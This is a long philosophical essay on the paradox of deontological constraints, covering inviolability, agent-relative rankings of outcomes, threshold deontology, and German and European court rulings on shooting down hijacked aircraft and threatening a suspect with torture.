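3. Nothing about the bystander is special. If any of the five had been in his place, the protagonist could have killed that person instead.
4. A permission to kill would therefore give everyone a lower status, including the five whom the killing would save.
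5. If the protagonist may not kill, everyone has a higher status. The five keep it even if they die, because their murderers do something impermissible to them.
6. People whom others may not sacrifice in this way are more important beings than they would otherwise be. The constraint expresses this greater worth, even though more people die.

On this account, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Intricate Ethics* explains in a review of Kamm's book, rights do more than protect people's interests.

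Forbidding one way of saving the five does not amount to approving of their deaths. This is a reply to the worry that step 5 is a trick, since it affirms the importance of five people who are left to be murdered. Burri (2016), in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, compares the prohibition to one against cheating on an exam. If a student must not cheat, it doesn't follow that she was right not to study, or that there is nothing wrong with failing.

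If the argument works, the protagonist is not being inconsistent. He values a status, and killing the bystander would not raise that status for the five, nor would sparing him lower it. In a passage that Richardson quotes, Kamm wrote that "the permission, not any actual violation of persons" would make people less inviolable.

If a single killing leaves everyone's status unchanged, the protagonist could wrongly kill the bystander, save four lives on balance and damage nobody's status. Bruns accepts this awkward consequence and replies that any theory with constraints implies that people can sometimes get better results by acting wrongly. He is right, but then the protagonist must refuse to kill because the bystander is inviolable, not in order to preserve inviolability, which the killing wouldn't threaten.

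Bruns uses a longer chain of killings to show that this reason does not depend on a special concern with one's own acts. A villain has sent a trolley toward five people. Bruce could stop it by pushing one man off a footbridge. He knows that if he doesn't, his sidekick Robin will push two men off another bridge to stop it. Bruce may not push the one man even to keep Robin from pushing two. Bruns says this is because Bruce has no permissible way to stop Robin, not because he puts his own record first. Similarly, someone who can't walk through a wall need not think that this wall is more important than others. And if a passer-by could hold Bruce back, the man he would push would give her a reason to do so, although the killing would not be hers.

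### Whether we have this status

Nagel's earlier account relied on what the agent intends, but he later gave a version of the argument from status. Like Kamm, he held that inviolability is not a condition such as happiness, and that someone who has it can still be violated. He argued that we would all be worse off if there were no rights, and that therefore there are rights. He meant worse off in a way that goes beyond any extra harm we might suffer. Bruns's example is that being tortured is bad, and being someone whom it is permissible to torture is bad in a different way.

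Nagel admitted that this was "a curious type of argument". A hiker caught without shelter would be better off if it were not raining, but that is no reason to think it isn't raining. Nagel thought ethics might be different because its conclusions are not factual. One morality could then be more likely to be true than another because it makes for a better world.

Bruns tries to make this more precise by contrasting moral status with the weather. Whether it is raining depends on the time and place, and once it rains, the alternative is no longer open. People's moral status doesn't depend on events in this way, so it always remains possible that they have a certain status and possible that they don't. He then argues that if we might have the higher status, and having it would be morally preferable, we should accept a theory on which we do.

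This still seems wishful to me. Even if a question is open, the more attractive answer may be no better supported than the others. People also disagree about which answer is more attractive, because a utilitarian of rights will prefer a morality that lets people prevent as many violations as possible. Bruns claims only to have shown that a belief in constraints is coherent. That answers someone who calls the belief irrational, but it is a weak justification to give five people for letting them die.

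A more promising approach is to argue from what people are like. Kamm told Voorhoeve that she didn't know what makes human beings inviolable, but suspected that it had something to do with their being rational. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whom Burri quotes, gave a fuller answer. He argued that a person consists of his body and mind, so it is fitting that he should have the main say over what others do to them. Quinn thought a morality that let us kill him whenever this was best for everyone would treat him "as a cell in the collective whole".

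Quinn's argument avoids inferring that we have a status from the fact that it would be nice to have. But it leaves out newborn babies, who can't yet run their lives by reason, though most people would think it wrong to torture one baby to stop the torture of five others. The five victims can also reply that their murderers are about to take away all their say over their own bodies. Burri takes this reply seriously. She thinks that people who value running their own lives have reason to care about what happens to them as well as about their status. This is one reason she would allow stepping on a stranger's toes to save five people from a murderer. When the stranger would die, she relies partly on our judgment that killing him is wrong, which inviolability explains, and partly on the appeal of inviolability itself.

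### Saveability

Shelly Kagan granted that a constraint makes people more important in one way, but pointed out that it makes them less important in another, because people also matter more if others must do more to save them. A rule against killing the bystander limits what anyone may do for the five, so it makes everyone more inviolable but less "saveable". Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen refined the point by describing a status closer to inviolability, which a person has if there are circumstances in which others may not allow her to come to harm. If both kinds of status count, we can't infer from greater inviolability alone that a constraint makes people more important overall.

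Kamm answered that Kagan had confused the worth of a person with the size of a group. Each of the five benefits from a permission to kill the bystander only because there are four others, and nobody proposes killing him to save just one of them. She said we should measure how saveable a person is by how great a loss, short of death, we would impose on someone else to save a single person from drowning. In her analogy, an owner might sacrifice a valuable jug to save a houseful of knick-knacks without thinking that any one of them was precious.

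Voorhoeve was not convinced, and suggested that the number of knick-knacks it takes might reveal something about the value of each. This seems right, since if the owner would give up the jug for three of them, she can't think they are junk. But it supports Kagan less than it might seem, because someone can set a high value on each of the five and still think it wrong to kill the bystander. The number of deaths a killing must prevent to be justified depends on both the strength of the rule against killing and the value of each life.

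Lippert-Rasmussen also found a problem with measuring inviolability by the number of situations in which it is wrong to harm a person. A morality could let people kill one person to prevent five killings but forbid them to turn the trolley in Switch. Compared with a morality with constraints, it removes one protection and adds another, so people might be just as inviolable under it. People's high overall inviolability would then not explain why it must be wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings.

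### Bruns's hyperinviolability account

In response, Bruns identifies a specific status he calls hyperinviolability. A being has it if it is wrong to harm that being in certain ways even to protect more beings of the same kind from the same sort of harm. He adds that only beings who can be wronged have this status. It may be wrong to trample a sunflower for no reason, but we don't owe it to the sunflower to leave it alone.

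People have hyperinviolability only if minimizing violations is wrong, so extra protection in Switch can't make up for its loss. Since this follows from the definition, a critic can ask why hyperinviolability should matter so much. Bruns answers that killing someone in order to use him is worse than killing him as a side effect. A morality that forbade turning the trolley but allowed people to use others to prevent killings would therefore give people more protection against the less serious kind of killing.

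Bruns answers Kagan by imagining two worlds. In Jen's world, nobody may kill one person to prevent the killing of two others. In Joe's world, people must do so. Joe seems more saveable than Jen because, if he is one of the two, others must kill to save him. But if he is the one whose death would save two others, people must kill him, and a passer-by may not rescue him. If Jen were about to be killed for the same reason in her world, a passer-by should rescue her.

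Bruns illustrates the contrast with a time bomb. A man can save two people from a trolley only by blowing up a house so that the debris blocks the track. He has planted the bomb, and ten seconds remain. If Jen is asleep inside, he was wrong to plant it and should defuse it. If Joe is inside, the man must let it explode. Bruns concludes that Jen and Joe are each more saveable in one position and less saveable in another, but only Jen is inviolable to this degree, so she has the higher status.

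One might object that Joe is more likely to be among the two than to be the one. Bruns replies that saving more people doesn't make any individual among them more saveable.

Bruns's answer to Kagan only partly succeeds. It shows that a permission to kill doesn't make people more saveable in every respect. But the passer-by is not permitted to rescue Joe because it is right to kill him, so Bruns seems to count the same fact against Joe twice, as a lack of inviolability and as a lack of saveability. If we count it once, Jen is ahead in one respect and Joe in the other, which is the result Kagan had already reached.

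Kamm's point about groups is the better reply. Joe has his advantage only when he is in danger with someone else, whereas Jen is protected as a single person, even when more people are on the other side. This reply doesn't require adding up the ways in which a person is important. Bruns himself finds that kind of calculation strange, and says he goes along with it only to answer the critics on their own terms.

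Even if Jen has the higher status, a critic can say that saving more lives matters more than having that status. A person about to be murdered might gladly accept a lower status in return for being rescued. This objection is the value paradox again, and Bruns concedes that he can't fully dispel it.

### Otsuka's objection from enforcement

Michael Otsuka's objection starts from the idea that a right is worth little if nobody may enforce it. If I had a right not to be tortured, but it would be wrong for me or anyone else to resist the torturer, I would hardly be in charge of my own body. Otsuka concludes that people's authority over themselves, or personal sovereignty, includes rights to defend themselves and to have others defend them.

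He then asks why such rights should hold only against attackers. If others may harm an innocent bystander to protect me, my right not to be killed becomes easier to enforce, but others may also harm me to protect someone else. According to Burri, Otsuka thinks that permission to kill one bystander to protect one other person would leave everyone less sovereign. But permission to maim a bystander to save someone's life, or to kill one to save several, might leave everyone more sovereign. If so, anyone who defends constraints by appealing to people's authority over themselves would have to accept that the protagonist may kill.

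Burri's reply compares people with states. Since Hugo Grotius in the seventeenth century, writers on the law of nations have held that a state under attack may fight its attacker but may not force a neutral neighbor to take part. If it could seize the neighbor's resources whenever it needed them, the neighbor would lose exclusive control of its territory, which is the main part of sovereignty. An attacker is different because it has chosen to violate another state's sovereignty. Burri argues that making it permissible to use innocent people for one another's defense likewise makes nobody more sovereign.

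This seems a good account of what "sovereignty" means, but Otsuka could restate his objection without the word. People want control over their lives, and for that they need others to actually leave them alone, as well as to have a duty to do so. Burri accepts a version of this point, as her remark about stepping on toes shows. She has a good case that permission to kill bystanders would not give people more authority over themselves, but it is harder to show that they should prefer this authority to better protection from murderers.

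### Respecting persons by saving more of them

Kamm, Nagel and Quinn all draw on Kant's idea that persons are ends in themselves and that nobody may treat them merely as means. David Cummiskey, in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996), starts from the same idea and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if rational beings have a special worth, then each of the five has it, and someone who takes that worth seriously has reason to protect as many rational beings as possible. Killing the bystander to save the five need not treat him merely as a means, because the protagonist can give the bystander's life the same importance as each of the others and regret being unable to save everyone.

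The usual reply is that Kant wanted people to respect humanity, not to produce more of it. Bruns similarly says that the idea of persons as ends guides our actions and is not a state for us to bring about. But Cummiskey isn't asking anyone to produce more people. The five already exist, and rescuing people is an ordinary way of showing that we value them. Kamm herself thinks that we should rescue five people from murder rather than one when we can do it without mistreating anybody.

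The worth of persons does not lead to a constraint by itself. A Kantian needs to add that respecting a person includes letting him decide whether to give up his life for others. This fits the way we treat consent. If the bystander offers to die for the five, many of us will feel differently about killing him, although his life is worth as much as before. Cummiskey's argument has difficulty explaining this, because equal concern for six lives would favor the killing whether he offered or not.

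### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Only the objections of individuals count, so the five can't combine theirs. The bystander objects to a principle that would allow the protagonist to kill him, while each of the five objects to a principle that would forbid it. If each person's objection is only that he would die, the bystander's is no stronger than anyone else's. The comparison may also change if people have to choose a principle without knowing who the victim will be.

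Scanlon's treatment of numbers makes the problem worse for a defender of constraints. He thinks that when a rescuer faces two equal claims, an extra person's claim on one side should break the tie, since otherwise that person's presence would make no difference. Otsuka suspects that this amounts to comparing groups after all. Even if it doesn't, the same reasoning again seems to favor killing the bystander.

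A contractualist can avoid this by denying that there was a tie. Bruns doubts that anyone can reasonably demand that others kill an innocent person for his sake, even if he can reasonably demand that they count him when deciding whom to rescue. That sounds right, but it assumes that the bystander has a stronger objection to being killed than each of the five has to not being rescued. Scanlon's test requires us to compare these objections, and it gives the bystander's more weight only if we already think he has a special say over what others do to him.

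## Whether constraints can be restated as rankings of outcomes

People who explain a constraint by pointing to the agent or the victim usually concede that refusing to kill the bystander leads to the worse outcome. Consequentializers instead give the agent a ranking of outcomes on which one killing by him is worse than five killings by other people, so he brings about the best outcome he can by obeying the constraint.

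Consequentializing a moral theory means ranking outcomes, for each agent, so that the act the theory requires always comes out best. Muñoz (2020) describes James Dreier's method for doing this in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*. If the theory forbids an act, the consequentializer counts it as bad in itself that the agent performed it.

### A separate ranking for each person

Suppose that each killing a person commits counts as −10 for him, and each killing by anyone else counts as −1. An observer who kills nobody whatever happens will then count each killing in the five-murderers case as −1.

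| Option | Killings | Protagonist's score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Five, by the murderers | −5 | −5 |
| Kill the bystander | One, by the protagonist | −10 | −1 |

The protagonist should refuse to kill, since refusing scores −5 and killing scores −10. The observer ranks the same two outcomes in the opposite order, although she and the protagonist agree about who kills whom. By the same weights, the murderers also act wrongly. If the protagonist refuses and four of the murderers go ahead, the fifth scores −14 by killing and −4 by stopping.

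Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, uses a pair of cases to show why it is difficult for everyone to share one ranking of outcomes. John must not kill one person to stop George from killing two, and George must not kill one person to stop John from killing two. A shared ranking would have to treat one killing by John as worse than two by George, and one by George as worse than two by John. But two killings by either man are worse than one by the same man, so one killing by John would have to be worse than itself.

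The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed in the early 1980s that value can be relative to the evaluator, so the same state of affairs can be better from one person's position than from another's. Douglas Portmore names him among the originators of the approach in *Consequentializing Constraints*. Hammerton (2017) points out in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* that an outcome in which John kills can be worse relative to John without being worse for him, since he might get rich by killing.

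### Why finite weights give way

Suppose the protagonist's own killing has weight 10 and each murder by others has weight 1. If killing the bystander would prevent ten murders, his options tie at −10, and if it would prevent eleven, he must kill. For any finite weight *w* on his own killing, he must kill once he can prevent more than *w* murders, so no finite weight forbids killing the bystander in every case.

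Threshold deontologists may welcome this result, but some would say the killing becomes only permissible once the murders outweigh it, whereas these scores make it obligatory.

An absolute constraint needs a different ranking, but that ranking can't treat a person's own killings as infinitely bad, because killing two people would then be no worse than killing one. Emet notes a similar problem with a shared ranking that treats every killing as infinitely bad, since a million killings would be no worse than one.

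The solution is lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order. The protagonist first compares how many killings he would commit under each option, and he considers other people's killings only to break a tie. He would commit one killing if he killed the bystander and none if he refused, so he should refuse, even if killing the bystander would prevent five million murders instead of five. But if he could stop the murderers without killing anyone, he would commit no killings either way, so he should stop them.

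One could instead keep the weights finite and count each additional murder half as much as the one before. If the first counted as 1, the total would stay below 2 however many murders there were, so it would never outweigh a killing that counts as 10. But the twentieth murder would count about two-millionths as much as the first, which would be terribly unfair to the twentieth victim.

### Portmore's Kantian ranking

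Portmore uses rankings to defend a constraint that isn't absolute. On his view, an act is permissible if the agent has no alternative whose prospects he ought to prefer. He contrasts this with Nozick's approach, on which a constraint forbids certain acts in the pursuit of any end. A ranking that gives one end lexical priority could forbid exactly the same acts, but the agent would refrain because that end always takes priority over his others, rather than because some acts are off limits whatever his ends are.

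Portmore argues that Nozick's followers need to talk about ends anyway. Someone who breaks a minor promise to save a life does the right thing but should still regret breaking it, which suggests that keeping her promises remains one of her ends. If she can save a life without breaking any rule, she should do it because saving lives is also one of her ends. He thinks we can reach the right verdicts just by saying which ends people should have and how much each one matters, without adding separate prohibitions.

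Portmore also thinks rankings handle indeterminate cases better. Lupe may have promised at a party to vote for a certain candidate, but she was on the borderline of being too drunk to make a promise, so there is no fact of the matter about whether she did. A flat rule against breaking promises doesn't clearly settle whether she may vote for someone else. Portmore can give her the aim of making it definitely true that she hasn't broken a promise, and he can weigh that aim against the good a better candidate would do. This advantage doesn't help much with the five murderers, because the protagonist would definitely be killing someone.

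Drawing on Kant, Portmore bases the ranking on the claim that persons have a kind of value that calls for respect. From the duty to respect them, he derives a duty to make it one's end never to treat anyone as a mere means. This end generally has priority over reducing the number of murders, so the protagonist should prefer refusing to kill the one person over killing them to save the five. The priority has limits, though. It might be permissible to murder one person to prevent hundreds of murders by others, or dozens that one would otherwise commit oneself.

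This requires Portmore to give up Kant's claim that a person's worth can't be traded for anything. He thinks we should reject the claim anyway, because it would rule out killing an attacker in self-defense. A Kantian could reply that people who defend themselves are removing a threat, not using the attacker, so self-defense doesn't show that we may trade an innocent person's life for other lives.

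### Whether everyone could have the same aim

Separate rankings have an awkward consequence for third parties. On the scores above, the observer ranks the protagonist killing the bystander above his refusing, so she should not stop him even if she could. Many people who think the killing is wrong would expect her to step in.

In 2013 Tom Dougherty proposed a rule that avoids this. Everyone should ensure that nobody commits a preventive killing, meaning a killing done to prevent more killings by others. In the five-murderers case, only the protagonist's killing would be preventive, since the murderers have other motives. Suppose a preventive killing counts as −10 for everybody and any other killing as −1. The protagonist and the observer then both score refusing at −5 and killing at −10, so he should refuse and she has reason to stop him. The rule also avoids Emet's problem about John and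 George, because only the one who kills one person to stop the other commits a preventive killing.

Dougherty's rule looks like an agent-neutral constraint, since it gives everyone the same aim. Hammerton tests it with a case in which one preventive killing would prevent two others. Tom and Mary are each about to commit a preventive killing, but would abandon their plans in horror if they saw you commit one. Your killing counts as −10 and theirs would together count as −20, so the shared ranking favors killing. A deontologist who objects to preventive killings would surely say that you shouldn't commit this one.

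The result looks even worse when we include the murders Tom and Mary are trying to prevent. Suppose each would kill one person to prevent two ordinary murders. If you do nothing, two people die, both in preventive killings, for a score of −20. If you kill someone, Tom and Mary give up and the four ordinary murders go ahead, for a score of −14. The ranking therefore places killing someone above doing nothing, even though five people die instead of two.

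Hammerton thinks the trouble lies in the word "ensure":

- If it means "guarantee", nobody can obey the rule, because nobody can stop every preventive killing.
- If it means "bring about as far as possible", everyone has the same aim, but you must kill someone to stop Tom and Mary.
- If it means "honor in everything you do", you must not kill, but each person now has a separate aim about their own conduct.

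He argues that any other attempt will fail in a similar way. When someone obeys a constraint even though breaking it once would have prevented several breaches by others, she succeeds in following it and they fail. This could not happen if the rule gave everyone a single shared aim, because they would all succeed or fail together.

John Broome suggested another possible counterexample, a rule that whenever a miner is trapped, everyone must devote all available resources to rescuing him, even if spending them on mine safety would save more miners later. Broome accepts that this rule is relative to time, but it seems to give everyone the same aim at any one time. Hammerton asks what you should do if two jealous rivals have lent their dump trucks to the rescue and will withdraw them if you lend yours. If you must lend your truck anyway, your aim concerns your own contribution. If you should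 keep your truck so that the rescuers have more trucks, your aim is to promote the rescue.

Buckland (2021), in *Agent-Relativity and the Status of Deontological Restrictions*, finds Hammerton's argument circular because it assumes that constraints rest on each person's special responsibility for their own acts, when they might rest on the inviolability of victims. This would be a good objection if Hammerton were trying to show what justifies constraints, but he says explicitly that a rule can give different people different aims even if the reason for it lies entirely in the victim. Anyone who thinks you may not kill to stop Tom and Mary from killing treats your killing differently from theirs, whatever the reason for the prohibition. Constraints therefore seem to be agent-relative in form.

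### Hammerton's trilemma

A deontologist who accepts this still has to decide what a constraint requires. Hammerton describes four rules on which a person should keep her own promise even if two strangers then have to break theirs. The rules differ on what Sylvia should do if she has made three promises and can keep either the one to César or the ones to Asha and Beth.

| Rule for Sylvia | All three promises are due now | César's is due now, the others next week |
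|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise | Both options are wrong | Both options are wrong |
| Never break a promise if you are able to keep them all | No verdict | No verdict |
| Break as few promises as possible | Break César's | Break César's |
| At each moment, break as few promises as possible at that moment | Break César's | Keep César's |

The same choice arises for killing. In one of Hammerton's cases, an anarchist changes his mind while throwing a grenade, too late to hold on to it. He can only flick his wrist one way, so that the grenade kills one person, or the other way, so that it kills two.

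The rules about breaking as few promises as possible are maximizing rules, since they tell Sylvia to make some quantity as large or small as she can. The other two are plain prohibitions, and they give her no advice. They don't even tell her that breaking two promises would be better than breaking all three. Hammerton concludes that deontologists face a trilemma:

- They can adopt a maximizing rule. But it would be strange for morality to require as much of something as possible if that thing had no value. If Sylvia's keeping her promises has value relative to her, the theory is a form of consequentialism.
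- They can adopt a plain prohibition and accept that morality has no advice for Sylvia.
- They can add a rule telling Sylvia to toss a coin or hold a weighted lottery. This gives her advice, but it denies that she should simply favor the larger number.

A deontologist might try to combine a plain prohibition on breaking promises with the instruction to break as few as possible when she can't keep them all. Hammerton replies that the instruction would give the right answers by itself, so the prohibition would be redundant. In his 2020 article he further concludes that if there are constraints, they are maximizing rules.

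The charge of redundancy seems hasty to me, because two theories can imply that Sylvia should do the same thing for different reasons. Perhaps César, Asha and Beth each have a claim on her, and she should satisfy two claims rather than one because the third person's claim has to make some difference. She could then favor the larger number without trying to minimize her own broken promises.

This would also explain why César has a complaint. Hammerton says that if Sylvia did anything wrong, she did it earlier, for example by carelessly making promises she couldn't keep. But suppose she was careful and an accident made it impossible to keep them all. She did nothing wrong earlier, yet she still seems to owe César an apology and perhaps some compensation.

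### What made consequentialism compelling

Many consequentializers want to keep the form of consequentialism because they find it hard to believe that producing the best outcome could ever be wrong. Muñoz argues that their method undermines this idea. He says the idea is compelling only if acting is just a way of producing outcomes, because then only an outcome could make an act wrong. But consequentializers think killing can be worse than letting die even when the two acts have the same effects.

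He imagines a villain who can make people disappear by willing it. In one story, five people are about to disappear, and the villain saves them by making a sixth person disappear. In another, all six are about to disappear, and the villain can save either the five or the sixth. He saves the five. Both stories end with five people alive and one gone, but the villain killed the sixth person in the first and only let him die in the second.

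A consequentializer can include the act in the outcome and say that one outcome contains a killing. Muñoz replies that the outcomes then differ only because the acts already differ. The acts seem to differ because of the situation the villain was responding to, since in one story the sixth person was safe until the villain acted. But if such facts can count against an act, so can the fact that someone has a right or that the agent has made a promise. It is then unclear why a theory must express everything in terms of outcomes.

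Portmore could answer that he needs only a weaker principle, that people should do whatever best achieves the ends they ought to have. This principle is hard to deny, but it leaves open which ends those are. If the protagonist should aim not to kill the bystander because the bystander has a right to life, that right gives him a reason to refrain before anyone ranks the outcomes.

### Whether one's own wrongdoing is worse

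Emet thinks that if one outcome is worse than another, it deserves more disfavor. So if my murdering John is worse relative to me than George's murdering him, I should disfavor it more. Emet finds this self-centered, especially since a constraint against killing one person to prevent fifty murders would require me to disfavor a murder I commit vastly more than one committed by someone else. People don't think this way about good deeds. If Jane could help a stranger slightly better than I could, I would be foolish to insist on helping him myself.

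In his example, you have deliberately injured a patient, who will die unless you treat him. Someone else has injured two other patients in the same way, and you can treat either your victim or both of theirs. If murders you commit are much worse relative to you than murders other people commit, it seems you should save your own victim and let the other two die.

Portmore replies that his theory doesn't imply this, and he uses a similar case about poison and an antidote to explain why. You treated your victim as a mere means when you poisoned him, and nothing you do now can change that. You can only affect how many people die, so you should save the two. He says much the same about Kamm's bomb case, where the agent already treated the five as mere means by planting the bomb.

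This is a good answer to the charge that Portmore cares only about clean hands. But Emet can still object that you have no reason to prefer five people being used by others to one person being used by you. The bystander can demand that you not kill him, but he has no claim on which outcome you prefer. So you may have to refrain from bringing about an outcome that you ought to prefer. Emet says parents are different because they owe it to their children to care especially about how the children's lives go.

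Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, gives a person a reason to refuse to kill one to prevent five killings, without treating a killing he commits as worse than anyone else's. He compares moral agents to managers who each look after one of a firm's accounts. All the money belongs to the firm, but each manager answers for his own account and may not run up losses on it to spare his colleagues larger ones. On his view, a murder is equally bad whoever commits it, but only the murderer is accountable for it.

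Suppose, for example, that a murder counts as −10 and an honest attempt to talk people out of murder counts as +1. If the protagonist pleads with the murderers and then refuses to kill, his account totals +1. If he pleads with them and then kills the bystander, it totals −9. He leaves out the −50 for the five murders because it belongs on the murderers' accounts.

An owner who wanted to maximize the firm's profits might still want a manager to take a loss of 10 to save the firm 50. Schuessler accepts that this can happen in business but thinks morality is different, because a system of separate accounts best protects human freedom and dignity. The five victims could reply that the system isn't protecting their freedom and dignity. Schuessler no longer has to explain why the protagonist's killing has greater weight, but he must explain why the murders the protagonist could have prevented don't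 count against him.

### Whether a ranking explains the constraint

According to Schuessler, Dreier held that only the verdicts of a moral theory matter. If so, a ranking that reproduces all of a deontologist's verdicts leaves out nothing important. Schuessler objects that two theories can agree on the facts while only one explains them. Until the seventeenth century, Ptolemy's earth-centered astronomy predicted the positions of the stars as well as its rival did, but it explained them less well. Dreier later accepted that a consequentialized theory should also include counterparts of the original theory's reasons.

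In the weighted example, we counted the protagonist's own killing as 10 because that number made refusing come out best. If we had thought he should kill the bystander, we could have chosen 2, and the ranking would have fitted that verdict just as well. The number therefore can't explain why he should refuse, even though it produces that verdict.

Portmore's independent reason for his ranking is that people deserve respect and we should not treat them as mere means. But this is a familiar Kantian explanation of constraints, and it would be no more or less convincing without the ranking. I think the restatement mainly describes the constraint, and that any explanation has to come from whatever justifies the ranking.

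A ranking that only describes a constraint can still be useful. The protagonist can rank outcomes consistently, choose the best one available to him, and still refuse to kill, so a constraint need not conflict with maximizing. This helps with what Bruns calls the rationality paradox, but it doesn't resolve his value paradox, because the five victims can still ask why the protagonist should care ten times as much about a killing he commits as about the murder of any one of them.

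## Whether a constraint gives way when enough is at stake

A protagonist who counts a killing he commits as ten times as bad as one committed by anyone else will refuse to kill a bystander to prevent five murders, but will kill the bystander to prevent eleven. Eleven may be too low, but many people who accept a constraint think that some number would be high enough. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, describes a plot to set off nuclear devices that will kill everyone from Washington to Boston. Janik can stop it only by removing a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, which will kill the bystander.

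Like the protagonist, Janik would be killing one person to prevent murders, in his case millions of them. An absolutist thinks he must not do it. A threshold deontologist agrees that nobody may kill the bystander to prevent five murders, but thinks Janik may kill to prevent millions. Threshold deontologists would disagree about a case with a thousand lives at stake. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes Nagel's suggestion that the prohibition on killing gives way at about fifty deaths. Moore, writing about torture, sets the threshold so high that perhaps no real interrogator will reach it.

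### The case for an absolute constraint

Kant endorsed a Latin saying that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates as "do justice though the world perish". His own German version is less alarming, since only the world's rogues perish in it. An absolutist need not be indifferent to disaster. He thinks he may not kill an innocent person, but he can do everything else in his power to stop the devices.

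In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of an absolute rule, that one must never knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. In 1958 she wrote that anyone who treats the judicial execution of an innocent person as an open question shows a corrupt mind, and that she did not want to argue with him. The Encyclopedia attributes this to impatience with the question, but an absolutist can give a reason for the impatience. Someone who asks how many lives it would take has already accepted that saving enough people could justify executing an innocent man, so the man's safety depends on how much others could gain from his death.

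The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, another absolutist, holds that such rules have absolute force, not just great weight. A rule that only had great weight could be outweighed if enough were at stake. Suppose terrorists will destroy a city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. The philosopher Saul Smilansky, whom Cook discusses, thinks that punishing the person might be the right decision, but that nobody could make it as a deontologist, because punishing the innocent is a "paradigm of injustice".

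According to the Encyclopedia, many would find it absurd for a theory to forbid torturing one innocent person when a million other innocent people in a city will otherwise die from a hidden nuclear device. An absolutist has to accept that doing the right thing sometimes has terrible results.

Some philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between absolutism and thresholds. Bernard Williams thought that such situations lie beyond morality, and that people in them just do what they have to do. Others hold that the torture would be wrong but the torturer would deserve praise for it. Neither view is much help to Janik in deciding whether to kill the bystander.

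### Two courts that set no threshold

Judges have had to decide whether real constraints give way. In January 2003 an armed man took over a light aircraft in Germany, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities evacuated the city center, and he landed after they met his demand for a telephone call. Two years later, a new law let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop the attack. As the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) recounts, six people who often flew challenged the law because it allowed the state to deliberately kill the victims of a crime.

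The court declared the provision void. It held that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in this way, and that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their dignity. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), explains that the hijackers already treat the passengers as objects, and that a state that killed them as a means of saving others would do the same.

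The judges rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway, holding that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. They called it an "unrealistic fiction" that passengers consent to this risk when they board. They saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers, who are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up their plan.

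The law would have let the state kill some innocent people to stop hijackers from murdering others on the ground. The court named no number of people on the ground that would make this permissible. According to the legal scholar Lepsius, the question was whether security concerns may override the life of individuals, and the court's answer was "definitely not".

The judgment is open to criticism on its own terms. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that the state's duty to respect and protect dignity also requires it to defend each person's life against unlawful attacks by others, so the people on the ground have a claim on the state too. The court replies that the state may protect them only by constitutional means, but this gives the passengers' claim priority without justifying that priority to the people on the ground.

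The state also probably would not be using the passengers, because shooting down the aircraft would protect the people on the ground just as well if the hijackers were alone on board. The rescue does not need the victims' bodies, so on that test the case looks more like Switch than Footbridge. The court therefore needs a broader principle than the right not to be used as a means.

The court also left one possible exception open. Some had argued that citizens may have to give up their lives if nothing else will save the state from destruction. The court answered only that the law did not concern attacks that threatened to destroy the state.

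The European Court of Human Rights applied a strict rule to a police interrogation in *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). According to Quimbee's summary, Magnus Gäfgen lured a child into his Frankfurt apartment in September 2002, suffocated him and hid the body. He then sent the parents a ransom note, and the police arrested him when he collected the money. The child was still missing. The court's *Forthcoming Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010) describes Gäfgen's complaint that the police threatened him with ill-treatment to make him reveal where the boy was.

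In its information note on the case, the European Court of Human Rights classes the threat as inhuman treatment and the punishment of those responsible as inadequate. According to Ast, in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights*, the ruling rests on the principle that the prohibition of torture allows no exemptions, even if another person's life is at risk. The prohibition protects more people than a rule against harming the innocent would, because it covers Gäfgen, who had kidnapped the boy.

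The majority let Gäfgen's conviction stand because it rested on a second confession and other untainted evidence. REDRESS's *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)* reports that some judges thought this did not take the principle far enough. They wanted courts to exclude evidence obtained by torture at all times, even when it makes no difference to the outcome. Their worry is understandable, since an absolute ban on ill-treatment is weaker if the authorities may still use the resulting evidence in court.

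The two rulings show that legal systems can work with a constraint that has no stated threshold. They are weaker evidence that Janik, who has no doubts about the facts, should let millions die, because courts make rules for officials who may misjudge a situation or abuse their powers. The German court noted that a minister deciding whether to shoot would not always know all the facts.

### Fixed and sliding thresholds

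A fixed threshold is the same for every constraint. If it is 1,000 lives, at least 1,000 lives must be at stake before anyone may kill an innocent person or tell a lie. That is clearly too strict about lying. On a sliding scale, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. In the Encyclopedia's example, stepping on a baby requires a much stronger justification than stepping on a snail. Cook expects most threshold deontologists to agree that saving a few lives might justify a lie but not a murder.

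Neither kind of threshold resolves the paradox. Someone who sets the threshold for killing at 1,000 avoids the absolutist's verdict about Janik, but she still forbids killing one person to prevent five murders, or 500, and has to explain why.

### One person short

Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) raises an objection about cases just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and a bomb will kill 999 hostages unless the police kill an innocent bystander. The police may not kill the bystander. But if they first trick one more person into walking up to the bomb, 1,000 lives will be at stake, and they may then kill the bystander to save all 1,000. By putting an extra person in danger, the police reduce the number of deaths from 999 to one.

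In Alexander's own version, the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden a bomb among 99 hostages, and a man in a wheelchair is close enough that the explosion may injure him. The police lure him closer, so that the explosion would kill him too and 100 lives are at stake. They then torture the terrorist's innocent mother until her son reveals where the bomb is. The man in the wheelchair ends up safer than if the police had left him alone.

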